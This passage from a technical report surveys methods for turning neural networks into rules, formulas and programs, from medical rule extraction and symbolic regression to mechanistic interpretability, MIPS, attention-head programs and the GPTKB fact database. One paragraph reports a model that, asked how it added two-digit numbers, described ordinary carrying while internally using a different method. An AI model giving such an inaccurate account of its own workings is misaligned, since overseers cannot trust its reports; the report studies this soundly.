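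Natural language is hard to represent with an automaton even without deep nesting. If there are 50,000 possible tokens, an automaton with only 1,000 states needs a transition table of 50 million entries, and 1,000 states are far too few to keep track of a conversation.

### Rules that beat the network

Some recent surrogates are more accurate than the networks they imitate. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) used artificial evolution to produce rule sets for three medical tasks. In each of 200 generations, their program scored 100 rule sets by how often they agreed with a trained network, then combined and mutated the best ones. In some experiments, it also favored rule sets with fewer conditions.

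Kodavanti and colleagues trained each network on patients whose measurements all fell in the middle of the usual range, then tested it on patients with more extreme measurements as well. The table gives the accuracy of the short rule sets when the middle range covered 80 per cent of the data. For comparison, it includes rules that the same kind of evolution produced from the original data, without a network.

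| Task | Network, typical patients | Rules from network, typical | Network, extreme patients | Rules from network, extreme | Rules from data, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100.0 | 94.7 | 75.9 | 92.5 | 92.2 |
| Heart disease | 88.8 | 89.3 | 77.7 | 84.8 | 84.9 |
| Diabetes | 74.9 | 72.4 | 69.2 | 69.8 | 70.9 |

Kodavanti and colleagues repeated this with two other cut-offs, 90 and 95 per cent. In seven of the nine comparisons, the short rules from the network did better than the network itself on extreme patients. But when the breast cancer network was trained on 95 per cent of the data, it was correct for 98.7 per cent of the extreme patients, while the rules were correct for only 93.0 per cent.

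Kodavanti and colleagues think the rules generalise better because they are too simple to fit noise, and because the network smooths out errors in the data before the rules are fitted. The first explanation fits the results well, although a network trained with more precautions against overfitting might have done better too. The evidence for the second is weaker. Without the reward for brevity, rules from the network beat rules from the data on extreme patients in eight of nine comparisons. With the reward, they did so in only four, so the network no longer clearly helped once the rules were short and could have been skipped.

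The better accuracy also reduces the rules' fidelity to the network, which the paper does not report. In the breast cancer row, the rules were right 16.6 percentage points more often than the network on extreme patients, so they must have disagreed with it on at least 16.6 per cent of those patients. A hospital might reasonably prefer the rules to the network, but it should not use them to explain what the network does with unusual cases.

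Rules can also reproduce a network's mistakes. When Kodavanti and colleagues assumed that the original data were lost and evolved rules from the network's answers to random inputs, accuracy on typical breast cancer patients fell from 89.9 to 82.4 per cent at the 95 per cent cut-off. They suspect that some random inputs fell in regions where the network had little training data and performed poorly. TREPAN carries the same risk because it also uses invented patients.

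### Networks that become formulas

There is no gap between the rules and the network if the network is itself a formula. Łukasiewicz logic makes this possible because it lets statements be partly true, with values from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are

$$\text{not }x=1-x,\qquad x\text{ and }y=\max(0,\,x+y-1),\qquad x\text{ or }y=\min(1,\,x+y)$$

If $x$ is 0.7 and $y$ is 0.6, then "x and y" is 0.3 and "x or y" is 1. When $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, the operations match ordinary logic.

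A network unit can compute these operations exactly. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs, each with weight 1, then adds a constant and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It computes "and" if the constant is −1 and "or" if the constant is 0. Changing an input's weight to −1 applies "not" to that input, provided the constant is adjusted to match. So if training leaves every weight at −1, 0 or 1 and every constant at the right whole number, a reader can go through the network unit by unit and write down its formula.

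It is hard to train a network to match a logical formula exactly. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro (2026) tried three methods on six datasets, with ten runs each. Two of the methods always reached whole-number weights, but the resulting units often combined their inputs in ways that matched no single logical operation, so the formulas were approximations. Only one formula in all these experiments was exact.

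That formula came from MONK-3, an artificial task about cartoon robots. It classes a robot as positive if two inputs, one for body shape and one for jacket colour, are both off, and it is right for 97.2 per cent of the 432 possible robots. Leandro blames the remaining errors on wrong labels, but MONK-3 has wrong labels only in its training examples. Under the true rule, a robot is positive if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal, or if it has a green jacket and a sword. If the two inputs stand for an octagonal body and a blue jacket, the formula covers only the first part of the rule. It would then be wrong about the 12 octagonal robots with a green jacket and a sword, which make up 2.8 per cent of the total. A formula can therefore describe a network exactly and still miss part of what the network was supposed to learn.

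Exactness also came with low accuracy. On heart disease, Leandro highlights a formula that uses five of 22 inputs and is right 85 per cent of the time. But over ten runs, the method that produced it averaged 60 per cent, about the same as calling every patient healthy. The other two methods averaged 57 and 61 per cent. About thirty years earlier, TREPAN's trees had averaged 81.8 per cent on data from the same 303 patients.

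### Logic programs for images

The medical tasks above all start from measurements that already mean something to a doctor, but photographs start as pixels, and a rule about the brightness of a single pixel would be useless. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, a 2020 paper on image-processing networks, judged that none of the many rule-extraction techniques had completely solved the black-box problem.

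*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes NeSyFOLD, which uses a neural network to process pixels and learns rules from the network's filters. The method starts with a trained image classifier such as VGG16, whose last convolutional layer contains several hundred filters, each responding to some visual pattern. NeSyFOLD runs the training images through the network and records whether each filter is on or off for each image. A rule-learning program then finds rules with exceptions, such as "the image shows a kitchen if filter 54 is on and filter 3 is off".

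NeSyFOLD replaces the numbers with words by taking the images that activate each filter most strongly and comparing the active region with hand-drawn outlines of objects. It divides the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover, and names the filter after the object with the highest score. The rules can then classify a room as a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no sink. Training the network so that only a few filters respond strongly to each kind of image often shortens the rules by more than 60 per cent, reportedly without reducing accuracy or fidelity.

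These rules do the job of all the layers after the last convolutional layer. In the standard version of VGG16, those layers hold about 124 million of the 138 million weights. But the other 14 million or so weights are still needed to turn pixels into signs of beds and sinks, which is the part nobody knew how to program.

The names can also mislead. If a filter's active region covers 100 pixels, a bed covers 150, and they share 75, the score is 75 ÷ 175, or about 0.43. If no other object scores higher, the filter is named "bed", although it may respond to any pale, flat surface. The bedroom rule would then look sensible to a reader but fail on a room with a large white table. This is Wentworth's complaint about labelled nodes. The logic program cannot correct the mistake because it receives only the filter's output.

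### Searching for formulas

Scientists usually want an equation more than a list of rules. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. A typical program starts with random formulas built from variables, constants and operations such as multiplication. It repeatedly changes them at random and keeps those that fit best for their length. It then reports the best formula of each length, so a person can choose between a short one and a more accurate one.

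The number of candidate formulas grows exponentially with length, so researchers use networks to make the search easier. Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Feynman*, trained a network on each set of data and used it to detect symmetries and ways of splitting the problem into simpler parts. Their program recovered all 100 equations taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while an earlier program recovered 71. This result helps explain Tegmark's optimism about extraction, though all 100 problems were known to have short answers.

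Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, went further and fitted formulas to the inside of a network. They simulated particles that attract or repel one another and trained a graph network to predict the particles' accelerations. One part of the network computes a message for each pair of particles, and another adds up the messages that reach each particle and predicts its acceleration. They penalised the network for using many numbers in each message.

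After training, the few numbers that mattered in each message were simple combinations of the components of the force between the two particles. Symbolic regression could then recover the force law from the messages. Splitting the network into parts made the search for a formula much easier.

They then tried a problem without a known answer, predicting how densely dark matter is packed around a given clump of it. On the training data, the network's average error was 0.063 and the extracted formula's was 0.081. On denser regions excluded from that data, the network's error rose to 0.142 but the formula's only to 0.089. As with the medical rules, the simpler model was more accurate than the network only on unfamiliar cases.

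In 2022, a team that included Cranmer trained a similar network on about thirty years of positions of the Sun, planets and larger moons, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. The team did not give the network the masses, but they did build in the assumptions that forces act between pairs of bodies, that each force has an equal and opposite reaction, and that acceleration is force divided by mass. Newton had to find these principles as well as the law of gravitation.

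### Orbits without gravitation

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a network without such assumptions. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position, which it did very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Symbolic regression instead found physically meaningless formulas, including one with a sine inside another sine, and the formulas differed between samples of solar systems. It did recover Newton's law when the predictions came from a model that used the true state of each system.

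It may seem odd that a network can predict orbits without the law that governs them, but this is easy to do. Suppose a planet moves in a circle through an angle $\theta$ between observations, and $x_t$ is its horizontal position at observation $t$. Then

$$x_{t+1}=2\cos\theta\;x_t-x_{t-1}$$

If $\theta$ is 60 degrees, $2\cos\theta$ is 1, so successive positions of 1 and 0.5 give a next position of −0.5, which is correct. A program can continue the orbit forever this way without using masses or forces. Kepler, too, described the planets' orbits accurately more than half a century before Newton explained them.

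The experiment gives strong reason to doubt that the laws of nature can be extracted from a network just because it predicts well. It is less decisive about what the transformer had learned, because Vafa and colleagues tested whether, with extra training, the network could easily use what it had learned about orbits to predict forces. The network might contain something like Newton's law in a form that this training failed to draw on.

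One could also fit a formula to the predicted orbits. Three successive positions are enough to estimate a planet's acceleration, though small errors in position could become large errors in acceleration. If the positions were accurate enough, the accelerations would follow Newton's law, and the law would be a faithful surrogate for the network's outputs even if the network had reached them by a method like the one above. Cranmer and colleagues fitted their formulas to a part of the network that had to represent something like a force, so their results are better evidence of how the network worked.

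### How the price of brevity depends on the task

Within one task, people can choose how much fidelity to give up. Gamal El-Din and colleagues also extracted rules from a network that uses census data to predict whether someone has a high income. The network was right 84.4 per cent of the time. A set of 45 rules covered 84.9 per cent of people and was right about 87.2 per cent of them. A set of 53 rules covered 94.0 per cent of people but was right about only 85.3 per cent of them. The people left out by the 45 rules were harder to classify. The network was right about only 71.9 per cent of them, and a small decision tree was equally accurate.

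The differences between tasks are larger and depend mostly on the inputs. In NeuroRule's breast cancer experiments, the short rule sets averaged only 1.5 to 2.5 conditions because people had already turned pictures of cells into useful measurements. The heart disease rules had 5 to 7 conditions and the diabetes rules 6 to 14, again starting from facts that doctors had chosen to record. The particle formulas were short because the network received positions and other physical quantities, and because part of its design could naturally represent a force. For photographs, NeSyFOLD's rules are short only because a network has already converted the pixels into features that roughly correspond to objects such as beds and sinks. Nobody has a ready-made list of measurements from which a few dozen rules could predict the next word of an ordinary conversation.

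## Recovering the algorithm inside the weights

The transformer that predicted orbits without Newton's law shows that good predictions reveal little about a network's method. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the method in the network's weights and activations. One of their most complete successes was recovering the algorithm of the modular addition network that RicG and Mayer used as an example.

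### Addition on a dial

Number the days of the week from 0 for Sunday to 6 for Saturday. Four days after Friday is Tuesday, because 5 + 4 = 9, and dividing 9 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 7, and a programmer can write it in one line:

```
(a + b) % 7
```

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on the same task with 113 in place of 7 and worked out how it got its answers. The transformer adds numbers as rotations, like turns of a dial. On a dial with seven positions, each step is about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Together they make 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2.

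The network stores each position as a sine and a cosine, and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry such as

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

For 5 and 4, this is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{7}$$

where the whole number $k$ is how many places the dial turns when a number goes up by one. For $a=5$ and $b=4$, the scores are:

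| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| $k=3$ | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Every row peaks at 2, but adding the rows gives the right answer a much larger lead. This matters more with 113 positions, because the two best wrong answers in any single row then score 0.998. The network used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With $k=14$ alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. If all five values count equally, its total is about 1.4, while the right answer scores 5.

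### Checking the explanation

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised the answers for those pairs and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right. The wave method had been forming for thousands of passes while the memorised answers were still there, so the change was less sudden than it looked. Training then removed the memorised answers, because it penalised large weights and the wave method worked with smaller ones. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never learned to answer the pairs they hadn't been trained on.

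So the same weights held something like a table of special cases at one time and a compact procedure at another. Both gave the right answers for the training pairs, so nobody could have told them apart by testing the network on those pairs.

To check their explanation, Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 units in the network's main hidden layer with the formulas they thought those units computed. The loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five waves from the output seriously harmed performance, but removing everything except the five waves cut the loss by 70 per cent. The explanation therefore described the useful part of the computation and left out some noise. The experiment closely resembles the one with curve detectors that one of 1a3orn's commenters had imagined, though it used a tiny network.

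The work took a lot of manual effort. In a later review of his post *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, Nanda was proud to have shown that such work is possible at all, but thought people often overrate it. He called the case unusually easy because the model was small and the task was clean.

The result also doesn't automatically carry over to other networks that do the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms. Some simple networks used every available frequency (56 for a modulus of 113), while transformers used only a few. The paper looks for one abstract algorithm that covers all these variants. If researchers find such an algorithm for a task, they can recognise it in the next network instead of starting again each time someone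 retrains the model.

### A task without facts

One line of code can replace the network's roughly 226,000 weights. But as Byrnes objected to Mayer, real-world tasks are different because they need unlabelled parameters.

Suppose a program must say whether the library will be open four days from now. It can still find the day with one line of code, but it also needs to know that the library opens on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Nobody can derive those opening days from the theory of addition, and no change of notation will remove the need to list them. With a thousand libraries, the program needs a thousand such lists, and the arithmetic is a negligible part of the program. Byrnes thought recognising objects was much more like this than like addition.

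He is right that nobody should expect a language model to shrink as much as the addition network did. But that network used 226,000 weights for a task that requires no facts except the modulus, so the number of weights is a poor measure of how much knowledge a network contains. Some of the weights in a large model may be similar overhead, but nobody knows how many.

### From recurrent networks to Python

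Nanda and colleagues reached their explanation by hand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate the whole process. Tegmark was one of the co-authors, and he and Omohundro had proposed this kind of automation the year before. Their system, MIPS, works in five stages:

1. It trains recurrent networks of different sizes on examples of a task, and looks for the smallest one that makes no mistakes on the test data. It then tidies the weights without changing what the network does, for instance by rounding any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
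2. It runs the network, records its states and looks for whole numbers behind them, using what the paper calls an integer autoencoder. If one number in the state only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5. The values are therefore 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, and MIPS uses those whole numbers instead.
3. It treats the network as a finite-state machine and writes its behaviour as lookup tables, which list the next state and the output for each state and input.
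4. It uses symbolic regression to find a short formula for each table.
5. It puts the formulas into a Python template that loops over the input.

For the addition of two binary numbers, MIPS found that about 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which is as many as two bits can represent. One bit was the digit to write down and the other was the carry. The lookup table came to this:

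| Number of 1s among the two digits and the carry | Digit to write | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The program then needed two lines to update them:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

`c` and `d` are the current digits, `b` is the carry, `a` is the digit to write, and `^` means "exclusive or". Children learn this method of carrying at school, but nobody had given it to the network. Michaud and colleagues also used Dafny, a language for writing programs with proofs, to prove that the program adds any binary numbers correctly. This is a small working example of Tegmark and Omohundro's safety plan, although people had to help with the proof.

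The tidying in the first stage makes the resulting program much easier to read. One network learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. MIPS produced symbolic programs from it with and without tidying, and both give the same answers. Without tidying, the program's five variables start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and it has lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. A reader would need some algebra to discover that these starting values together mean no numbers have arrived yet. With tidying, the program stores the last five numbers under separate names and adds them.

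### What MIPS could not extract

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in its benchmark, where solving a task means producing a Python program that makes no mistakes. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. So for nearly half of the tasks, a network had an exact solution that MIPS couldn't extract.

MIPS extracted a program for a running total modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8. It also failed at finding the largest number so far and checking whether brackets balance. Michaud and colleagues blamed two main problems. In some networks, noise put a few wrong whole numbers into the lookup table. A person could disregard these errors, but MIPS looked for a formula that matched every entry and found none. Other networks, including those that found the most common number in a list, stored information as continuous quantities,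 so there were no whole numbers to find.

GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved 30 of the tasks by writing code from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS did not. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the two approaches complement each other, which was fair in early 2024. But GPT-4 Turbo received only one short pair of lists in each of its three attempts, while the networks trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps. Language models have also become much better at programming since then, so the 13 tasks are weak evidence that extraction still has an advantage on problems this small.

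The more lasting advantage is that MIPS doesn't depend on published algorithms, so it could in principle find a new one. The benchmark could not show this because Michaud and colleagues chose tasks with known solutions.

### A transformer designed for extraction

Recurrent networks are a convenient place to start because they store all their memory in one state. Transformers are harder, partly because of superposition. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a new network, the Discrete Transformer, that never mixes its variables.

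In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its results to a shared list of numbers, so one number can contain parts of many results. The Discrete Transformer gives each result its own slot. Its attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, can only copy a number from one position to another. Small sub-networks do most of the calculation, and each usually takes two numbers and returns one, which makes it easy to find a formula for it with symbolic regression.

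Copying from exactly one position is a yes-or-no choice, which gradient descent can't improve in small steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore started with soft choices and gradually hardened them by lowering a setting called temperature from 10 to 0.1. If a head gives one position a score of 2 and another a score of 1, then in the usual scheme, at a temperature of 10, about 52 per cent of the result comes from the first position and 48 per cent from the second. At 0.1, more than 99.99 per cent comes from the first.

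After training, their program checks whether each head follows a recognisable pattern, such as copying the number one place back or the largest number in a recent window. It fits a formula to each sub-network, then works backwards from the output and substitutes each formula into the next. For the parity of the last two bits, the raw result is a clumsy expression full of constants such as 0.41 and 3.57. An algebra program simplifies it to

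$$x_t+x_{t-1}-2x_tx_{t-1}$$

which is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The programs extracted from the new design were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. The new design also succeeded on five tasks that involve continuous quantities, such as a falling object's height, which MIPS cannot handle. Its program for binary addition was 99 per cent accurate, so it did not implement addition correctly. On a task about motion in a magnetic field, accuracy was 2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also left out tasks whose rules don't fit the formulas they could search for, such as recognising palindromes.

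Zhang and colleagues found that changing a network's design changed the algorithm it learned. A network that had to find the larger of two numbers normally used arithmetic, but when they removed the sub-networks, it learned to identify the larger number and copy it. For a weight on a spring, the usual program was $y_t=y_{t-1}-y_{t-2}+x_t$. When they hid the two most recent values of $y$, they got the equivalent program $y_t=-y_{t-3}+x_t+x_{t-1}$. An extracted program may therefore describe one network accurately without being the only good theory of the task.

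The restricted network combines only a few numbers at a time, so some calculations need more layers as the input gets longer. Zhang and colleagues tested only small models. Their method can't decode an existing language model, because it requires training the restricted network from scratch.

### Programs in place of attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied language models that others had trained. For each token, an attention head assigns shares that add up to 1 to the tokens it can access, and passes on information from them in those proportions. Hayes and colleagues tried to write Python programs that predict these shares from the text alone.

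They ran each model on simple children's stories and gave a summary of each head's shares to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote a program to reproduce those shares. After seeing the program's best and worst results, the language model could revise it once to improve it. The project covered 1,664 heads across four models, and the language model cost about $150 to use.

To score a program, they took the real and predicted shares of attention for each pair of tokens, added up the smaller of the two across all pairs, and divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head divides its attention 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 among three tokens, and the program gives everything to the first, the smaller shares total 0.7 and the larger ones 1.3, so the score is 0.54, or 54 per cent. The best programs averaged 69 per cent for GPT-2 and 79 per cent for Llama-3B, a newer and larger model, although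 an appendix gives 61 per cent for GPT-2.

For 95.8 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent of those in TinyLlama, a third model, some program written for another head fitted better than the one written for that head. Hayes and colleagues infer that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. But the result also means that the language model was not very good at working out what a particular head did, and that much of the success came from choosing programs afterwards from a large collection.

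They then replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the best matches. On the same kind of stories that the programs came from, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average, which means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token fell by about 14 per cent. On multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning, they could replace 30 to 40 per cent of the heads without a significant loss.

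A model may also do well without a head because the head was doing little. Since a head's attention shares must add up to 1, a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to attend to something, often the first token. Hayes and colleagues therefore compared replacing heads with their programs to simply switching off the same heads. On perplexity, the programs did better at every level of replacement in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or switched off. On the multiple-choice questions, the two methods gave nearly the same results until about half the heads were affected in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. The question-answering results for these two models are therefore weak evidence that the programs captured anything important, while the perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence.

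### What remained neural

Even where a program replaced a head, it computed only which tokens the head attends to. The network still determined what information was passed on and how it was used. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the part of a head that computes which tokens to attend to has about 98,000 weights. Replacing that part in a quarter of the 144 heads makes about 3.5 million weights unnecessary, which is less than 3 per cent of the model's 124 million. Replacing it in all of them would make about 11 per cent unnecessary.

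Some programs may still rely on neural networks, because Hayes and colleagues let them use spaCy, a language-processing library whose standard grammatical analysis comes from a trained network.

In this report's terms, the programs are surrogates for parts of a network. They predict a head's behaviour from the original text, whereas the head operates on what earlier layers have computed. Running the programs inside the model is still a much stronger test than comparing outputs, because later layers must use the programs' output as input.

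The experiment is the closest anyone has come to replacing a language model with code one piece at a time. If replacing each quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16 per cent, replacing all of them would raise it by 81 per cent, since $1.16^4$ is about 1.81. The real increase would almost certainly be larger, because the first quarter contained the heads that were easiest to imitate. Hayes and colleagues expect better programs to make the increase smaller, and note that a substantial fraction of heads still score below 60 per cent.

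### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that language models solve arithmetic problems with "a bag of heuristics", many partial rules that are each too weak to give the answer. One unit favours the answers 5, 05 and 005, and the researchers classified it as responding both to a pattern of digits and to results between 4 and 6. This makes a language model's arithmetic harder to recode than one might expect from the small addition network, which learned a neat procedure from far fewer examples.

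A simplified example shows how such rules can work together. For 47 + 28, one unit might favour answers from 70 to 79 and another answers that end in 5. Neither unit adds the numbers, but 75 is the only answer that both favour. If the first unit's range is slightly wrong, the model may answer 65 or 85, a mistake that a program with a carry digit wouldn't make.

Researchers at Anthropic reported something similar in 2025. One of their models added two-digit numbers by estimating the size of the answer along one path and working out the last digit along another. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the ordinary method of carrying. So asking a model to write out its method may produce a correct program that has little to do with what happens inside it.

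These findings are awkward for both sides. People have a complete theory of addition, so the complexity here comes from the network rather than from addition itself. A recoding could remove it, as the bridge view predicts. But a faithful copy of the model's method would be a long list of overlapping rules. In a subject without a known theory, nobody could be sure whether such a list could be reduced to a short rule or was already the best available description.

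The difference from the small network probably comes from training. The small network only did addition, and the penalty on large weights favoured a single compact method. Addition is a tiny part of what a language model learns. A unit that is correct on many sums lowers the loss immediately, and there may be little pressure to replace it with a tidier method.

### Whether complete reverse engineering is possible

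*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as resting on the belief that a trained network has a mechanistic description people can understand, and that careful experiments can uncover it. The paper cites the many interpretable mechanisms that researchers have already found in large models. They are good evidence that parts of these models have such descriptions, but they don't show that the rest do, since researchers tend to report the parts they managed to understand.

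*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, reports that many researchers doubt full reverse engineering is possible. Nanda came to share this doubt, despite his success with the addition network. According to the review, work so far has covered only toy models and small fragments of larger ones, and results from toy models may not apply to large networks. The review also warns that a neat explanation may be one that people have imposed on the network. One way to guard against this is to replace parts of the network with the explanation, as Nanda's team did.

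By 2026, researchers openly disagreed about what to aim for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes pragmatic interpretability from an ambitious version, which aims to reverse-engineer a model completely and produce a theory that predicts what it will do. Supporters of the ambitious version particularly emphasize measuring progress. Completely rewriting a language model would require either the ambitious version to succeed or a way to write the same abilities from scratch.

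Progress is hard to measure because an explanation can account for nearly all of a model's performance and still omit much of the information it stores. Suppose a model stores a thousand facts that each matter once in a million tokens, and storing a fact makes the right token 100 times more likely when it matters. Leaving all thousand out of the explanation would raise perplexity by less than half a per cent.

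Some researchers now try to make networks easier to understand by changing their design, as Zhang and colleagues did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this a practical route towards the ambitious goal, but says it is unclear whether it can ever lead to complete understanding. To use this approach, the owner of a large language model would have to train a new model under the design restrictions, and the new model might be less capable than the old one.

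## Programs that models write to do a network's job

Someone who wants to replace a network with code can ask a language model to write a program for the same task, then test the program and run it instead. This avoids having to decode the network's weights, which superposition and other problems make difficult, but it also makes it less clear what a success shows.

### Stating and rediscovering

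When a language model writes a program, it may be stating something it already uses or working out a new solution. If a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, and also lists Canberra beside Australia in a table of capitals, both probably come from the same stored fact. But if it writes a program that adds numbers by carrying digits, the program may not be based on the model's own method of adding, as in Anthropic's study of two-digit sums.

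Comparing mistakes helps show whether a program uses the network's method or a new one. A program that repeats the network's mistakes probably uses the same method. If the program succeeds where the network fails, at least part of its solution is new.

A program that states knowledge gained in training supports the claim that a system can restate what training found. Tegmark's conjecture about the share of knowledge that can be extracted depends on programs of this kind. A rediscovered solution shows only that a program for the task exists and that a model can find it. That may be all the owner wants, but it is little evidence of what the network contains.

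### A language model's facts in a database

The clearest case of stating is *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for facts, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush. Each fact had to be a triple, such as "Merlion statue, height, 8.6 metres". A program picked out new names in the answers and asked about each of those, repeating this for ten layers. After 18 days and $14,136 in fees, it had 100 million triples about 6.1 million people, places and other things.

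GPTKB collected about 7,000 facts per dollar, whereas Cyc cost nearly seven dollars per rule. But the two collections contain mostly different kinds of knowledge. The GPTKB procedure moves from one named thing to the next, so it mostly gathers facts that an encyclopaedia would contain, while Lenat wanted Cyc to contain the knowledge that encyclopaedias leave out.

An automated check of 1,000 triples against the web found 75.5 per cent true and 19.5 per cent false, with the rest plausible but unconfirmed. People who checked 100 triples found 75 per cent true. According to *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025), this accuracy is much better than that of earlier databases that programs compiled from text, but clearly worse than that of databases that people maintain.

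Some of the trouble arose because the database identified things by name. The city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* shared an entry, while "New York City" and "The Big Apple" had separate entries. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) gave every entry its own number and a short description. Each time a name came up, a language model was given the triple it came from and the most similar existing entries, and determined whether the name belonged to one of them. The new database has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million things. Human judges rated 94.5 per cent of a sample of 200 as true and 2 per cent as false.

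If these samples are representative, the older database contains about 75 million true facts and 20 million false ones, and the newer one about 36 million true and fewer than a million false. The newer database is therefore much more accurate but has about half as many true facts. Some of the improvement depends on the descriptions. When an automated judge rated the triples without them, the share rated true fell from 92.8 to 80 per cent, because a triple about "Munich" is hard to check without knowing which Munich it refers to.

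The errors suggest that the databases do record what the models contain. GPT-4.1 and one of Meta's Llama models both gave a wrong birth date for the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. An entry shown in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced the method, lists an invented spouse for the cartoonist Jorge Cham. A single query showed that for most marriages in GPTKB v1.5, only one spouse's entry names the other. Language models have the same weakness when they answer questions. In a database, one rule could fix it by adding "B is married to A" wherever "A is married to B" appears.

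Anyone can download GPTKB 2.0 and look up facts without the model they came from, so in that sense the network is dispensable. But someone who asks a question in English still relies on an AI agent to find the relevant entries and translate the question into a database query. The database also can't identify which of its 38 million facts matter to a problem, and that is much of what people use a language model for.

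### World models from many small programs

In games, researchers have asked language models to write down how a world behaves after watching it for a short time. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, did this for two Atari games, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player climbs ladders, jumps over skulls and collects keys. Earlier systems had searched for one program that predicted everything. Such a search gets much harder as the program grows, and it is difficult to fix one part without breaking another. PoE-World combines hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". It builds them in a loop:

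1. A language model sees short stretches of a demonstration lasting less than a minute, and writes small Python programs that could explain them.
2. The system turns each program's prediction into probabilities, with most on the predicted value and a little on the alternatives. A program has no influence on anything it doesn't mention.
3. Gradient-based fitting gives each program a weight according to how well it helps to predict the demonstration.
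4. The system deletes programs with very low weights, plays the game, and repeats the process with what it has seen.

If $p_i$ is the probability that program $i$ gives to some outcome and $\theta_i$ is the program's weight, the combined probability is proportional to

$$\prod_i p_i^{\theta_i}$$

Suppose the player presses left and his speed can become −2, 0 or 2. A good program gives −2 a probability of 0.9 and the other two speeds 0.05 each, while a bad program gives 0 a probability of 0.9. If both programs have a weight of 1, their combined prediction gives −2 and 0 about 49 per cent each. If fitting reduces the bad program's weight to 0.2, the probability of −2 rises to 87 per cent.

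A separate planner used the combined model to choose moves. The table compares the planner's scores with those of other players. The *Pong* score is the player's points minus the opponent's when one side reaches 21, and a score of 100 in *Montezuma's Revenge* means the player collected a key.

| Player | *Pong* | *Pong* with three balls | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Montezuma's Revenge*, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
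| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| One large program with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing each move | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network, 100,000 steps of training | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
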